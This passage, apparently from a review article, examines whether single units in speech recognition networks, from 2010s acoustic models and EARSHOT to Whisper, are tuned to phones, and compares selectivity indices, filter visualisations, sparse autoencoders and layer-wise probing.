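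The deeper layers mostly helped separate examples that are easy to confuse, while acoustically distinctive examples were already separable in the shallow layers. The slides illustrate this with the voiceless stops /p/, /t/ and /k/, whose confusable examples start close together and move apart from layer to layer. A node in the first layer can thus detect an easy variant well, but a quiet or heavily blurred /t/ may need several layers of processing before any node separates it from /k/.

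In 2017 the same group described the computation in another way. Nagamine and Mesgarani (2017), in *Understanding the Representation and Computation of Multilayer Perceptrons*, wrote the network's action on each input as a linear transform. The algebra is simplest for units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For a given input x, each unit is then either on or off. If D_k(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit in layer k that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, the output scores of a network with five hidden layers are (leaving out constant offsets)

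$$z(x) = W_6\, D_5(x)\, W_5\, D_4(x) \cdots D_1(x)\, W_1\, x = M(x)\, x$$

where each W is a layer's fixed matrix of weights. With sigmoid nodes, the entries of D are other numbers that depend on the input, but the principle is the same. Each row of M(x) is a template for one phone, laid over the 11 input frames. The network multiplies the template by the input to get that phone's score. Because M depends on x, the template for /t/ need not be the same for "stop" as for "tea".

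In a talk abstract on the same work, *Feature Representation and Transformation in Multilayer Perceptron Acoustic Models*, Nagamine (2017) reported that the network forms prototypical templates that model the variations of each class. This finding agrees with the 2015 account of a phone as a collection of variants, although it comes from the function the network computes, not from a selectivity index.

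The algebra also shows that a node in the first hidden layer has one fixed template, its row of W_1, which determines its tuning, whereas a node in the fifth layer has a different template for each pattern of activity in the layers below. Two nodes might both score as selective for stops, but the shallow one would apply the same filter to every stop, while the deep one could apply one filter to [p] and another to [k].

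### Filters in a French phone recogniser

Nagamine and colleagues used fully connected layers, in which every node receives the whole input. In *Inferring phonemic classes from CNN activation maps using clustering techniques* (2016), Pellegrini and Mouysset asked whether Nagamine's findings also held for a convolutional network. They trained their network on 100 hours of French newspaper text read aloud by 120 people. It had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by three fully connected layers of 1,024 units and an output for each of 33 French phones. Each filter outputs a small grid of values called an activation map.

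For each phone, Pellegrini and Mouysset took 100 examples that the network had classified correctly. They grouped each layer's activity into 33 clusters without using the phone labels, then checked how well the clusters matched the phones. The F-measure (F1 score) rose from 34% in the first convolutional layer to 74% in the last hidden layer. Clustering the raw input had already given 30 to 40%, so the first layer had done little to separate individual phones. The analysis left out the network's mistakes, and its phone error rate was 26.7%, so the clusters in every layer probably look cleaner than they would in ordinary speech.

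An algorithm that set the number of clusters automatically produced seven, which followed broad phonetic classes. One contained 92% of the nasal consonant examples, another 81% of the examples of four fricatives, and another 68% of the examples of the six stops. Vowels fell into four clusters: closed, open, rounded and nasal. The French /r/ and /l/ were spread over several clusters. A second algorithm produced 17 clusters and divided the stops further, with /t/ in one cluster, /p/ and /k/ in another, and the voiced stops in a third.

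These clusters support the idea that phonetic features organise a layer, but they are weaker evidence that individual units are tuned. In its closest look at a single filter, the paper averages one of the 32 first-layer maps over 100 examples of each of seven vowels. The map changed steadily with the first formant, which rises as the mouth opens, and hardly at all with the second, which depends on how far forward the tongue is. The filter seems to detect mouth opening, or simply energy at certain low frequencies. Some maps do not correspond to phonemic categories, and Pellegrini and Mouysset listed these in their conference slides as a subject for further study.

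### How much of the tuning comes from the labels

Training on phone labels pushes a network to separate phones, so selectivity in its fifth hidden layer is expected. This reasoning applies less to the first hidden layer, because five more sets of weights lie between that layer and the output, and they could extract phones from many different mixtures of features, including ones with no phonetic interpretation. The labels also don't contain phonetic features. The usual training loss depends only on the probability of the correct phone, so it penalizes confusing /p/ with /b/ as much as confusing /p/ with a vowel if that probability is the same. When first-layer nodes group phones by manner or place, the grouping must come partly from the sounds themselves. The alveolar unit in Elman and Zipser's network supports this, since the codes for the three kinds of [d] were arbitrary.

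However, if the grouping comes from the sounds, it might appear without any labels. Räsänen, Nagamine and Mesgarani (2016) tested this in *Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks* by comparing a network trained on phone labels with two kinds trained without labels. An autoencoder learned to reproduce its input, and a deep belief network learned the statistics of its input one layer at a time. The network trained on labels had five layers of 256 nodes, like the 2015 network. All of the networks were trained on 4,620 TIMIT sentences.

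The researchers then used each layer's activity to classify 19,706 test inputs, giving each input the most common label among the inputs with the most similar activity. In the labelled network, accuracy for phones rose with depth, by up to 11%, and sensitivity to the speaker's gender fell. The unlabelled networks showed no comparable changes. The table gives the percentage of inputs classified correctly in some of the versions they tried.

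| Unlabelled network | Property | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 256 nodes per layer | phone | 64.0 | 59.9 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
| Autoencoder, 256 nodes per layer | gender | 84.7 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| Autoencoder, 8 nodes in the middle layer | phone | 60.6 | 57.4 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Deep belief network, 256 nodes per layer | phone | 62.0 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 55.2 | 54.6 |

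The best version trained without labels improved on the raw input by only 2.7%. The pattern was the same on a simpler set of recordings from a single speaker. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the sound, including the pitch and formants of the particular voice, so its training does not encourage it to discard speaker differences, whereas training on phone labels does.

Much of the phone information in an early layer is already present in the input, and networks trained without labels preserve it about as well as they preserve anything else. The labels account for the increase in phone information with depth and for the loss of gender information. The first-layer findings of 2015 are therefore good evidence that single nodes can line up with phonetic features without being explicitly trained to do so, but poor evidence that those nodes encode more than acoustics.

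### Fewer informative nodes in deeper layers

Räsänen and colleagues also examined single nodes, and their results complicate the 2015 account. For each node, they calculated the mutual information between its activity and the phone labels, which is the number of bits that the activity reveals about the phone. In the labelled network, deeper layers as a whole separated phones better, but the values for single nodes clustered near zero and fewer nodes were highly informative. They inferred that the higher layers use a distributed code in which the same node helps to encode several phones. They warned against confusing a node's selectivity for a coherent subset of sounds with an ability to represent an abstract category.

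The measurements can be consistent with the report that selectivity becomes more explicit in deeper layers, even though they seem to contradict it. With 40 equally common phones and nodes that are either on or off, a node that is on for exactly 20 of the phones provides 1 bit of information about the phone. A perfect detector of one phone provides only 0.17 bits, because it is off 97.5% of the time and then rules out just one phone. A node that detects a single variant, covering a quarter of one phone's frames, provides 0.03 bits even if it never gives a false alarm. Mutual information would therefore fall if nodes became more specialised, but it would also fall if each node came to mix unrelated phones, so the averages alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

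The design of the labelled network may also have contributed. Räsänen and colleagues assigned each phone a random list of 40 numbers and trained the network to produce the average of the lists for the phones in its 11 frames, so every output value depended on every phone. Phone-specific nodes in the last hidden layer are less useful for producing these outputs than for producing 41 separate phone outputs, as in the 2015 network. The layers still became more phonemic with this output code, so the effect of the labels does not require an output unit for each phone.

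Some single-unit tuning arises without labels. Elman and Zipser trained a network with six hidden units to reproduce its input, using the same nine syllables. One unit was strongly on for syllables with [a] and off for those with other vowels, two were on for two of the consonants and off for the third, and two had no obvious interpretation. In their experience, the fewer hidden units a network had, the more closely the units followed the sound types. The sparse-coding network that scored well on PSI in its higher layers also learned from unlabelled speech.

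The negative result of 2016 applies to deep belief networks and autoencoders of that period, but no longer holds for newer training methods. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (2023) reports that more recent speech networks learned the contexts of phonemes and syllables from unlabeled natural speech.

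## Phone-tuned units in recognisers trained without phone labels

Networks trained without phone labels are a harder test of the idea of phone-tuned units, because they could identify letters or words through patterns that no phonetician would recognise. Researchers have looked for phone-tuned units in three such networks: a convolutional network that outputs letters, a recurrent network that outputs arbitrary codes for words, and Whisper. In each they found units, or small groups of units, with recognisably phonetic responses. The evidence about single units varies considerably in strength, because researchers mostly examined groups of units in the convolutional network, scored every unit in the recurrent network, and relied on one person listening to recordings for Whisper.

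### Averaging a letter recogniser's responses

In *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2020) studied an 11-layer convolutional network that turns spectrograms into letters. It was trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings with transcripts but no phone labels, so they got their phonemes from a second network trained to convert spelling into dictionary pronunciation.

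Krug and Stober's method comes from research on brain waves. An electrode on the scalp picks up so much unrelated activity that the response to one sound is hard to see, so researchers play the sound many times, line up the recordings and average them. In an artificial network, the same input always produces the same activity, so Krug and Stober instead wanted to average out the variation between speakers and pronunciations.

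Aligning the examples is the difficult step, because the network takes in a long stretch of audio for each letter and the relevant sound can fall anywhere in it. For each layer, they calculated the gradient of the predicted letter's score with respect to every activation, which measures how much a small change in that activation would alter the score. They then shifted the layer's activity so that the moment with the largest product of activation and absolute gradient was centred. They included the activation because a prediction can be very sensitive to an inactive unit.

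Next, they averaged the shifted activity over all examples of a phoneme and subtracted the average over the whole data set, which removes activity common to every sound. They also averaged the gradients for that phoneme, scaled them to run from 0 to 1, and used them as a mask. For filter n, phoneme p and time t, the resulting profile is

$$G_n^{(p)}(t) = s_n^{(p)}(t)\,\bigl(\bar a_n^{(p)}(t) - \bar a_n(t)\bigr)$$

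where the two averages are of the filter's activity for the phoneme and for all sounds, and s is the scaled gradient. Suppose that a filter's activity is 0.5 on average and 0.9 for /ae/, the vowel of "had". Its profile value is 0.32 if the scaled gradient is 0.8, but only 0.04 if the gradient is 0.1. A filter that responds strongly to a phoneme without affecting the output therefore almost disappears from the profile.

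To rank the filters, they reduced each profile to one number, the filter's responsiveness:

$$r_n = \operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_t G_n(t)\Bigr)\cdot \sum_t |G_n(t)|$$

A filter with profile values of 0.3, 0.4 and −0.1 has a responsiveness of 0.8. One with values of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.4 has a responsiveness of 0.9, although its activity falls almost as much as it rises. The formula also compares filters for a given phoneme rather than phonemes for a given filter. A filter that responded equally to all vowels could be among the most responsive to each, because the consonants would lower its overall average. High responsiveness to /ae/ therefore does not imply selectivity for it.

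Krug and Stober then took the five most responsive filters for a phoneme and looked for the input that would drive them hardest. They started from a spectrogram of faint random noise and adjusted it in 16 steps to minimise

$$L = -\sum_{n:\,r_n>0} u_n \;+ \sum_{n:\,r_n<0} u_n$$

where u_n is the filter's value before its non-linear step, at a single moment. Minimising L raises the filters that respond positively and lowers those that respond negatively. Two further penalties discouraged spectrograms with too much energy.

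For /ae/ in the second layer, the best input had high energy near 700 and 1,900 hertz, the vowel's first two formants. The average spectrogram for /ae/ had peaks in the same places. The vowel /aa/ shares the formant near 700 hertz but has its second near 1,200, so the five filters together are selective for something more specific than an open vowel. For /t/, the best input contained several sudden drops from high to low energy across most frequencies, while a real [t] has one such burst. No filter's average response peaked twice, so the researchers thought the repeats came from filters detecting the burst in different contexts.

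The result shows that a network trained on letters has a small group of filters for which the input that most activates them together resembles a particular vowel, but not that any one filter is tuned to that vowel. Two of the five might respond to energy at 700 hertz and the other three to energy at 1,900 hertz. Krug and Stober optimised the filters together because, citing Morcos and colleagues, they held that class-specificity is spread over several units. They left out the optimal inputs for deeper layers, which were distinguishable from one another but repetitive and unnatural. The clearest evidence therefore comes from a layer close to the spectrogram, where tuning to a vowel is hard to distinguish from tuning to two frequency bands.

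### How well the averages line up

If the aligned examples are often centred on the wrong sound, a filter's averaged "/t/ profile" will include its response to the neighbours of /t/. Stober's laboratory tested the alignment in *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (2021), a later article with a slightly revised method. A letter can represent different phones, so the test required networks that output phonemes. The researchers trained a 12-layer and a 6-layer version on TIMIT and checked the centre of each example against the hand-made labels.

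| | 6-layer network | 12-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted phoneme at the centre before alignment | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| At the centre after alignment | 59.3% | 38.8% |
| Within 16 milliseconds of the centre after alignment | 80.3% | 58.6% |
| Average error | 26 ms | 37 ms |

The highest possible figure was 93.6%, because some examples did not contain the predicted phoneme. The researchers argued that an average is sound as long as most examples line up, and they attributed the deeper network's lower score to overfitting. They thought the network had memorised parts of its small training set and could predict a phoneme without using the sound. That may be right, but in the deeper network most examples line up only if errors of up to 16 milliseconds are allowed. The 2020 letter recogniser was about as deep but learned from a much larger collection, which should reduce overfitting. However,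 nobody can run the same test on its letters.

The alignment procedure puts each layer's most influential moment at the centre, so the average response would tend to peak there wherever the influential sound was. This also affects another of Krug and Stober's 2020 findings. They found that the filters' responses to /ae/ and /t/ peaked close to the centre, and inferred that the network relies on the phoneme itself rather than the sounds around it.

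### Looking for phones on a map of filters

Neighbouring patches of the brain's cortex often respond to similar things, while the order of filters in a network's layer is arbitrary. In an earlier experiment, described in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019), Krug and Stober tried to give the filters a meaningful order. They arranged each layer of 256 filters in a 16-by-16 grid and added a term to the training loss that encouraged filters in the same 3-by-3 neighbourhood to have similar weights. The term had very little effect on the network's performance.

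Krug and Stober computed the input that most strongly activated each of the nine filters in the map's most responsive patch, and the input that most strongly activated all nine together. They saw no pattern typical of the phoneme, though the joint input should show one if the phoneme had its own patch. For /t/, many regions of the map were strongly active at once. Krug and Stober concluded that the features were still spread over too many regions.

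Five filters chosen for their responsiveness gave a recognisable /ae/ in one network, whereas nine neighbouring filters gave nothing recognisable in another. These results are consistent if a phone depends on complementary filters. Filters for energy at 700 and 1,900 hertz have different weights, so a rule that groups similar weights will place them far apart even if both respond to /ae/. The three /t/ nodes in Nagamine and colleagues' acoustic model were complementary in much the same way. Krug and Stober proposed constraining the filters' activity instead of their weights. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022), Krug, Ratul and colleagues later arranged the units of trained networks by similarity of activity, but they tested the method on image classifiers.

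### Phoneme scores in a network that learned words

Magnuson and colleagues did score every unit. They built EARSHOT, which recognises single words, to model human listening rather than to transcribe speech. Every 10 milliseconds it receives the energy in 256 frequency channels, passes it to one layer of 512 recurrent units, and outputs 300 numbers. The target for each word is a code in which ten randomly chosen numbers are 1 and the rest are 0. The targets therefore don't mark the sounds that words such as "beaker" and "beetle" share.

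The team trained the network on 1,000 words generated by a text-to-speech program with ten voices, five female and five male. They trained ten versions, each without one of the voices, and scored the units on 719 two-phoneme syllables in each of the ten voices.

The phoneme selectivity index (PSI) identified 239 of the 512 units (47%) as selective, and the equivalent index for phonetic features identified 156 (30%). In the human recordings that inspired the analysis, about 20% of electrodes met the criteria. Many of the units had high scores for several similar phonemes, such as those that share a manner of articulation. In a sample of 24 units, responses to phonemes tended to be somewhat sharper than responses to features. This would be expected of units tuned to one or two phonemes, because a feature average also includes the other phonemes in the class.

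These counts are uncertain because they depend on settings that the article and its supplement report differently. The article gives a margin of 0.30 and a window covering the first 100 milliseconds of the phoneme, while the *Supplementary Materials* (2020) give a margin of 0.15 and a window of 60 milliseconds. The supplement also states that the phoneme analysis excluded only units with a PSI of zero for every phoneme. A unit could therefore count among the 239 if it responded clearly more strongly to one phoneme than to a single other one, whereas the acoustic-model analysis in Mesgarani's slides required a PSI of 25.

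### The match with human recordings

Magnuson and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare EARSHOT with the electrode data from Mesgarani and colleagues. For each of 14 phonetic features, they listed the selectivity scores of all the units. They calculated how different each pair of lists was, which gave a 14-by-14 table, and made the same kind of table from the electrode data. The two tables had a correlation of 0.895, and the equivalent tables for phonemes had a correlation of 0.607. They also shuffled the scores randomly a million times, and no shuffle produced a correlation close enough to either figure to suggest that it arose by chance.

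The shuffles rule out coincidence, but the match could still arise from overlap between the features. In the study's feature list, every high vowel is also voiced, syllabic and sonorant, so any system that responds to speech sounds will tend to give those features similar scores. For comparison with the phoneme scores, the team built a third table from the textbook definitions alone, using no network or brain data. It correlated at 0.487 with EARSHOT's table and 0.652 with the human one, so the definitions matched the human data slightly better than EARSHOT did. Both systems clearly reflect phonetic structure, but the match is not evidence of any further similarity.

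The analysis compares whole patterns across 512 units with whole patterns across the electrodes, so the two systems could agree closely even if no single unit behaved like any electrode.

EARSHOT was not compared with a network that never learned words. The unsupervised network in *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding* is one such network, and it had 173 phoneme-selective units in its highest layer. EARSHOT's units are therefore better evidence that phonetic tuning can arise without phone labels than that learning to recognise words produces it.

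EARSHOT was also less accurate on new voices. It recognised 88% of the items it had trained on and 67% of new words from familiar voices, but only 33% of words from a voice it had not been trained on, ranging from 4% to 78% depending on the voice. Magnuson and colleagues accept that the model may have partly memorised its training patterns. A unit tuned to the [b] of nine synthetic voices would get a high PSI for /b/ without representing the phone as human listeners do.

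Results from a successor model strengthen this concern. In *Recurrent neural networks as neuro-computational models of human speech recognition*, Brodbeck, Hannagan and Magnuson (2025) trained similar networks on 2,934 words from 15 synthetic voices and one human speaker. On the human speaker's training recordings, a 512-unit network identified the right word before the phonemes heard so far should have been enough to do so. It had probably learned small acoustic details of the individual recordings. The effect was weaker for the synthetic voices, which sound more alike. The researchers reduced the problem by changing the training loss to penalise the network less for activating other possible words early in a word.

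### What an average over time misses

Each unit in EARSHOT is a long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, which has an internal memory as well as an output. In simplified form,

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

where c is the memory, h the output and g the new input. The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1 and control how much the unit keeps, takes in and passes on. If f stays at 0.95 and nothing new comes in, 36% of the memory remains after 20 steps, or 200 milliseconds. If o is near zero, the output is near zero whatever the memory holds. A selectivity score based on the output over the first 60 or 100 milliseconds therefore covers only part of what the unit does.

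Magnuson and colleagues also plotted the units' responses over time and sorted them by shape:

| Response after a phoneme begins | Share of units |
|---|---|
| Brief, tied to the start | about 5% |
| Tied to the start, then sustained | about 20% |
| Delayed | about 35% |
| Early onset | about 4% |
| Inactive after the start | about 3% |
| Complex | about 29% |
| Little or no response | about 4% |

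Units that respond only to [b] can still differ in when they respond and for how long, as three invented examples show. The first is at 0.8 for 50 milliseconds and then returns to zero. The second rises to 0.4 at once and stays there for half a second. The third stays at zero for 150 milliseconds, then rises to 0.8 for 100 milliseconds. Over a 100-millisecond window, the first two have the same average, 0.4, and so the same PSI. But only the first marks the moment of the [b], as people usually imagine a phone detector doing, while the second stores the fact that a [b] occurred. The third has an average of zero and a PSI of zero for every phoneme, although its later activity alone would be enough to tell that a [b] had occurred.

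In running speech, an analysis that matches activity to frame labels would wrongly treat the delayed unit as tuned to whichever vowels tend to follow [b]. The EARSHOT analysis avoids that error by using isolated syllables, but it takes absolute values, so it cannot distinguish a unit that swings from 0.5 to −0.5 from one that stays at 0.5.

Over a third of the units are delayed and almost as many are complex, so the published PSI scores probably miss a good deal of phone information and could make simple tuning seem more typical than it is. Magnuson and colleagues expect that "complex population responses are essential" to how the network gets from sound to words, and that its units do not work as simple phoneme detectors. In the abstract, they call what the network learned a distributed phonological code. They do not use their unit scores, the best available for a network trained on words,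 to argue for a code made of single units.

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* describes an alternative to phone-tuned units in an LSTM network that repeats words. The network takes phoneme symbols as input, so it is not a speech recogniser. The analysis joins the outputs and memories of all 128 encoder units into one list of 256 numbers and treats each phoneme as the change it makes to that list. In the paper's example, replacing the change for /n/ with the change for /s/ turns "ant" into "ast". If a recogniser stores phonemes in this way, the average output of a single unit is the wrong thing to measure.

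Brodbeck and colleagues sorted the units of their networks into as many as 64 groups by their activity, summed the activity in each group, and used the sums to predict magnetic recordings of brain activity. They grouped the units because, among hundreds of units given separate weights, a few may resemble a brain response by chance, and even untrained networks can predict brain activity surprisingly well. One of their better models explained 11.2% more of the variance than acoustic measures alone. The group sums show when the units are active but give little information about which phones they respond to.

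### Listening to units in Whisper

Ellena Reid's *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023) examined Whisper tiny, the smallest model in a widely used family of speech recognisers. The model has 39 million parameters and four encoder blocks. In each block, an attention step combines information from different times, and then a two-stage network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each time step separately. Reid looked at the 1,536 units between the two stages of each block's MLP.

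The method was to run 10,000 two-second clips through the encoder, find the clips that activated a unit most strongly, and listen to the sound at the moment of peak activity. For the third block, Reid published a label for each of the first 50 units. Their order in the layer has no meaning, so this is a fair sample, not a selection of the best cases. The labels sort as follows:

| What the label names | Units | Examples |
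|---|---|---|
| One sound | 23 | m, w, l, p, s |
| Several similar sounds, or a class | 8 | j/ch/sh, b/d, "vowels" |
| A sequence of sounds | 6 | st, is, the, air |
| Noise, or a microphone turning on | 3 | |
| No label | 10 | |

Of the 50 units, 37 (74%) have a speech label, although the network learned only to produce text. Several sounds have more than one unit, with three for "w" and two each for "l", "p" and "th". Nagamine and colleagues similarly found several nodes for one phone.

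The labels are everyday spellings, which do not match phones one to one. "Th" covers two English phones, and "c" and "q" are presumably both [k], so the 23 units in the first row are not necessarily tuned to 23 single phones. A bigger limitation is that top examples leave out weaker responses. At 50 time steps per second, the clips contain a million steps, and listening to the ten strongest clips covers only ten of them. The labels therefore come with no hit rate or false-alarm rate. Reid also warned that relying on examples from one data set may bias the results towards what that data set contains.

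In late 2024, Sadov's *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* described a browser tool that displays the clips with the strongest activity for any unit. Sadov reported that the results for this block agreed with Reid's table, but knew the labels in advance. A stricter test would have listeners label both the units and random mixtures of units blind, to find out how often a recognisable sound comes up by chance.

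In the last encoder block, Reid's examples include one unit for "f" but also one for "said" and one for "way" or "wait". In a comment on the forum version of the post, Reid reported finding nothing "listenable" in the first two blocks and guessed that their units follow frequency patterns. This need not conflict with the early-layer tuning in other networks, because a unit that follows one formant can have a high PSI for several vowels even if a listener hears nothing in particular in the clips that activate it most.

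Jasper, a much deeper convolutional letter recogniser with ten blocks of five layers, has a similar progression. Judging by the 20 half-second clips that most strongly activate each filter, many shallow filters seem to respond mainly to one phoneme, while deeper ones respond mainly to longer words or parts of words. But most of the clips for a shallow filter that seemed tuned to /o/ came from men, and for many other shallow filters, over 90% of the clips came from speakers of one gender. Filters with this gender skew become rarer with depth. A half-second clip also holds about five phones, so some of the phonemes counted for a filter are just neighbours of the one that activated it.

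### Units that respond to several phones

Reid listened to clips from the whole range of a unit's activity, not only the top, and found that some units responded to more than one sound. Unit 1 of the third block seemed to respond to a single phoneme when most active, but across its full range it responded to "sh", "ch" and "j" at different levels. Unit 3 responded to both "c" and "g". Reid called these units polysemantic.

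A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) describes this as the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features have to overlap. English has only about 40 phonemes, far fewer than the number of units in a layer of 1,536. But Whisper also handles many other languages, noise and parts of words, so it may still have too few units.

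A simpler explanation for these two units, though, is that each responds most strongly to one sound and less strongly to similar ones. "Sh", "ch" and "j" are made in almost the same place in the mouth, and [k] and [g] differ only in voicing. Sadov repeated the test on unit 1, heard "sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr" at lower activity levels, and pointed out that all of them sound somewhat like "j". High activity could mean that a "j" is nearly certain, and lower activity that one is possible. The unit in Elman and Zipser's network that was on for both [g] and the vowel [i] does not fit this pattern. Recordings that change in small steps from "sh" to "j" could help to test this explanation, since a graded unit's activity should change steadily along the series.

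Sadov found the negative values more puzzling. In unit 0, the most negative values fell on "m" sounds, as positive activity did, although they might be expected to mark the absence of an "m". In unit 1, values between −0.17 and −0.15 appeared just before and just after strong positive peaks. Sadov took this as evidence against a simple linear code.

The shape of the activation function can account for much of it. Whisper's MLP units use a function called GELU:

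$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

where x is the unit's total input and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At x = −3, the output is −0.004. It reaches its minimum of −0.17 at about x = −0.75, returns to zero at x = 0, and then rises with the input. An output of −0.17 is therefore not the opposite of a strong response. It occurs when the input is only slightly below zero. If unit 1's input is normally well below −0.75 and climbs above zero for a "j", its output has to dip on the way up and again on the way down. An "m" that almost activates unit 0 would leave it near the same minimum. This also means that taking absolute values, as some selectivity scores do, would count a near miss in a GELU unit as a moderate response.

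### From single units to learned features

In Whisper's encoder, each attention step and each MLP adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. One could rotate the coordinates of this sum and adjust the weights that read from and write to it without changing the transcripts, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to match a phone. This argument doesn't apply to MLP units, because GELU acts on each of them separately.

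For the residual stream, Reid therefore trained sparse autoencoders and listened to the clips that most strongly activated each feature. The published examples include features for "r", "n" and "p" after the last block, and for "l", the "I" of "time" and the group "an/in/on" after the third block. Sadov trained another autoencoder, with only 200 features, on the third block, and most of its features combined similar sounds, such as "ch" and "sh". Sadov also found features for "s", "t/d" and the word "you" in Whisper large-v3, which has about 40 times as many parameters as the tiny version. *AudioSAE* later applied the method to every encoder layer of a Whisper model and reported that over half of the features reappeared when training started from different random values.

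A learned feature for "p" is a direction that may draw on every unit in the layer, so finding one does not show that any single unit is selective for "p". Later work on Whisper has tended to study such features or whole layers. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, call Reid's post the first large-scale interpretability analysis of Whisper, but their experiments probe entire layers and replace the output of entire components. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) maps the phoneme selectivity of electrodes on the human temporal lobe rather than of units in Whisper, and it predicts the electrodes' activity from a whole Whisper layer. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) studies individual units, but in a general-purpose audio model rather than a speech recogniser. It assigns them to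 musical genres and emotions in speech, with 22 units assigned to both anger and happiness.

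## The case that phone information is spread across the layer

A layer can identify phones reliably even if each of its units is almost useless alone. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and each unit's average response to [s] is a tenth of a standard deviation above its average response to other phones. Each unit then has an AUC of 0.53 for [s], barely better than chance. If the units vary independently, summing their responses multiplies the difference by 1,000 but the standard deviation by only about 32. The two averages are then 3.2 standard deviations apart, and the AUC of the sum is 0.99.

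A linear probe computes weighted sums of this kind. It multiplies the layer's activity h by a list of weights w, and it could reach the same result if a matrix R first mixed all the units together, provided that the mixing is reversible:

$$w^\top h = \left(w^\top R^{-1}\right)(R\,h)$$

Mixing a layer's units usually destroys the tuning of single units, but a linear probe can extract just as much phone information from the mixed layer. Probe accuracy can therefore be high whether a layer has no tuned units or a perfect detector for every phone. Finding out whether a few units hold most of the phone information also requires scoring individual units.

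### Frame-by-frame probing of DeepSpeech2

In a 2017 study, Belinkov and Glass trained a separate probe on each layer of two DeepSpeech2 recognisers that had learned to transcribe audiobooks. The full version had seven recurrent layers, and the lighter version had five LSTM layers of 600 units each. The probes learned from 3,696 TIMIT sentences, which contain about 988,000 frames at the input and 234,000 time steps after the two convolutional layers. A probe that always guessed the most common phone, [s], would have been right 7.25% of the time.

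Even the raw spectrogram gave fairly good accuracy, and the first convolutional layer improved on it. Accuracy then dropped sharply at the second convolutional layer, rose again through the recurrent layers, and fell near the top. The best recurrent layer was the fifth in the full version (33.67%) and the third in the lighter version (37.77%), but the input and the first convolutional layer did better than either.

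The probe thus identified phones from the recurrent layers far more accurately than chance, but less accurately than from the spectrogram. Nagamine and colleagues, however, found that phones became easier to separate with depth in acoustic models trained on phone labels. Belinkov and Glass suggested that the upper layers of a letter recogniser trade local detail for the longer-range information needed for spelling. The two recognisers fit this explanation, since the full version made fewer word errors (12% against 15%) even though phones were harder to identify from its recurrent layers.

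Time resolution explains part of the pattern. When Belinkov and Glass ran the trained convolutions with a stride of one instead of two, accuracy still dropped sharply at the second convolutional layer but fell less at the top. Giving the probe a window of neighbouring time steps raised accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points, though the trend across layers stayed much the same. Information about a phone is therefore spread over neighbouring time steps as well as over units.

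The input and the first convolutional layer were again best for identifying broad classes such as stops, nasals and vowels, which suggests that the upper layers had not replaced phones with more abstract categories. The main exception was affricates such as [ch], which were easier to identify from the fifth recurrent layer than from the input. An affricate is a stop that runs into a fricative, so a single frame of sound may not be enough to recognise it.

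The probes in this study had a hidden layer, so the results do not directly show what a linear classifier could extract. Belinkov and Glass also tried one, which was less accurate but gave similar trends across layers.

### Phonemes and letters in English and Arabic

Belinkov, Ali and Glass (2019), in *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, repeated the analysis with the lighter design. They probed an English recogniser on two collections of recordings, and an Arabic recogniser that they had trained on 700 hours of Al Jazeera broadcasts. The labels came from forced alignment and covered 40 English and 34 Arabic phonemes. Probe accuracy followed the same curve in all three data sets. It rose at the first convolution, dropped sharply at the second, rose steadily through the recurrent layers and fell at the last one.

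They also trained probes to predict the letter at each time step, to test whether the last layer loses phoneme information because it is turning phonemes into spelling. The table gives the relative drop in probe accuracy from the second-to-last recurrent layer to the last.

| Probe target | TED-LIUM (English) | LibriSpeech (English) | MGB-2 (Arabic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes | 6.36% | 5.49% | 12.94% |
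| Letters | 5.05% | 4.35% | 10.60% |

The loss for letters is slightly smaller than the loss for phonemes, as the spelling explanation predicts. But it is still about four-fifths as large, so a shift from sounds to spelling can explain only a small part of the drop.

Accuracy for most places and manners of articulation followed the same curve across layers. Belinkov and colleagues found that the English and Arabic curves correlated at 0.87 for place and 0.82 for manner. The curves for English labials and Arabic bilabials correlated at 0.98, even though the two groups contain different sounds. High correlations are easy to get here, because each curve has only about eight points and nearly all the curves share one dip and one rise. The correlations still count against the idea that each phonetic feature has its own layer.

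In another test, the researchers trained probes to identify a phoneme up to three places before or after the current one. Accuracy fell only moderately for past phonemes but quickly for future ones, a difference the researchers attributed to recurrent layers that run only forwards. The activity at one time step therefore carries information about several successive phonemes. A pattern spread over the whole layer could produce this result, but so could units like those in EARSHOT that keep responding long after a phoneme begins.

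### The geometry of phone, word and speaker classes

*Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (Stephenson, Feather and colleagues, 2020) describes a layer's response to one example of [s] as a point in N-dimensional space, where N is the number of features in the layer. The responses to many examples of [s], from different speakers and in different words, form a cloud of points called a class manifold.

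Their main measure, capacity, reflects how easily a flat boundary can separate such clouds. Each of P classes is randomly assigned to one of two sides. With enough features, a flat boundary can almost always put every point on its assigned side, but with too few, it almost never can. Capacity is P/N, where N is the number of features at which half of the random assignments succeed. A higher capacity means the same number of classes can be separated using fewer features.

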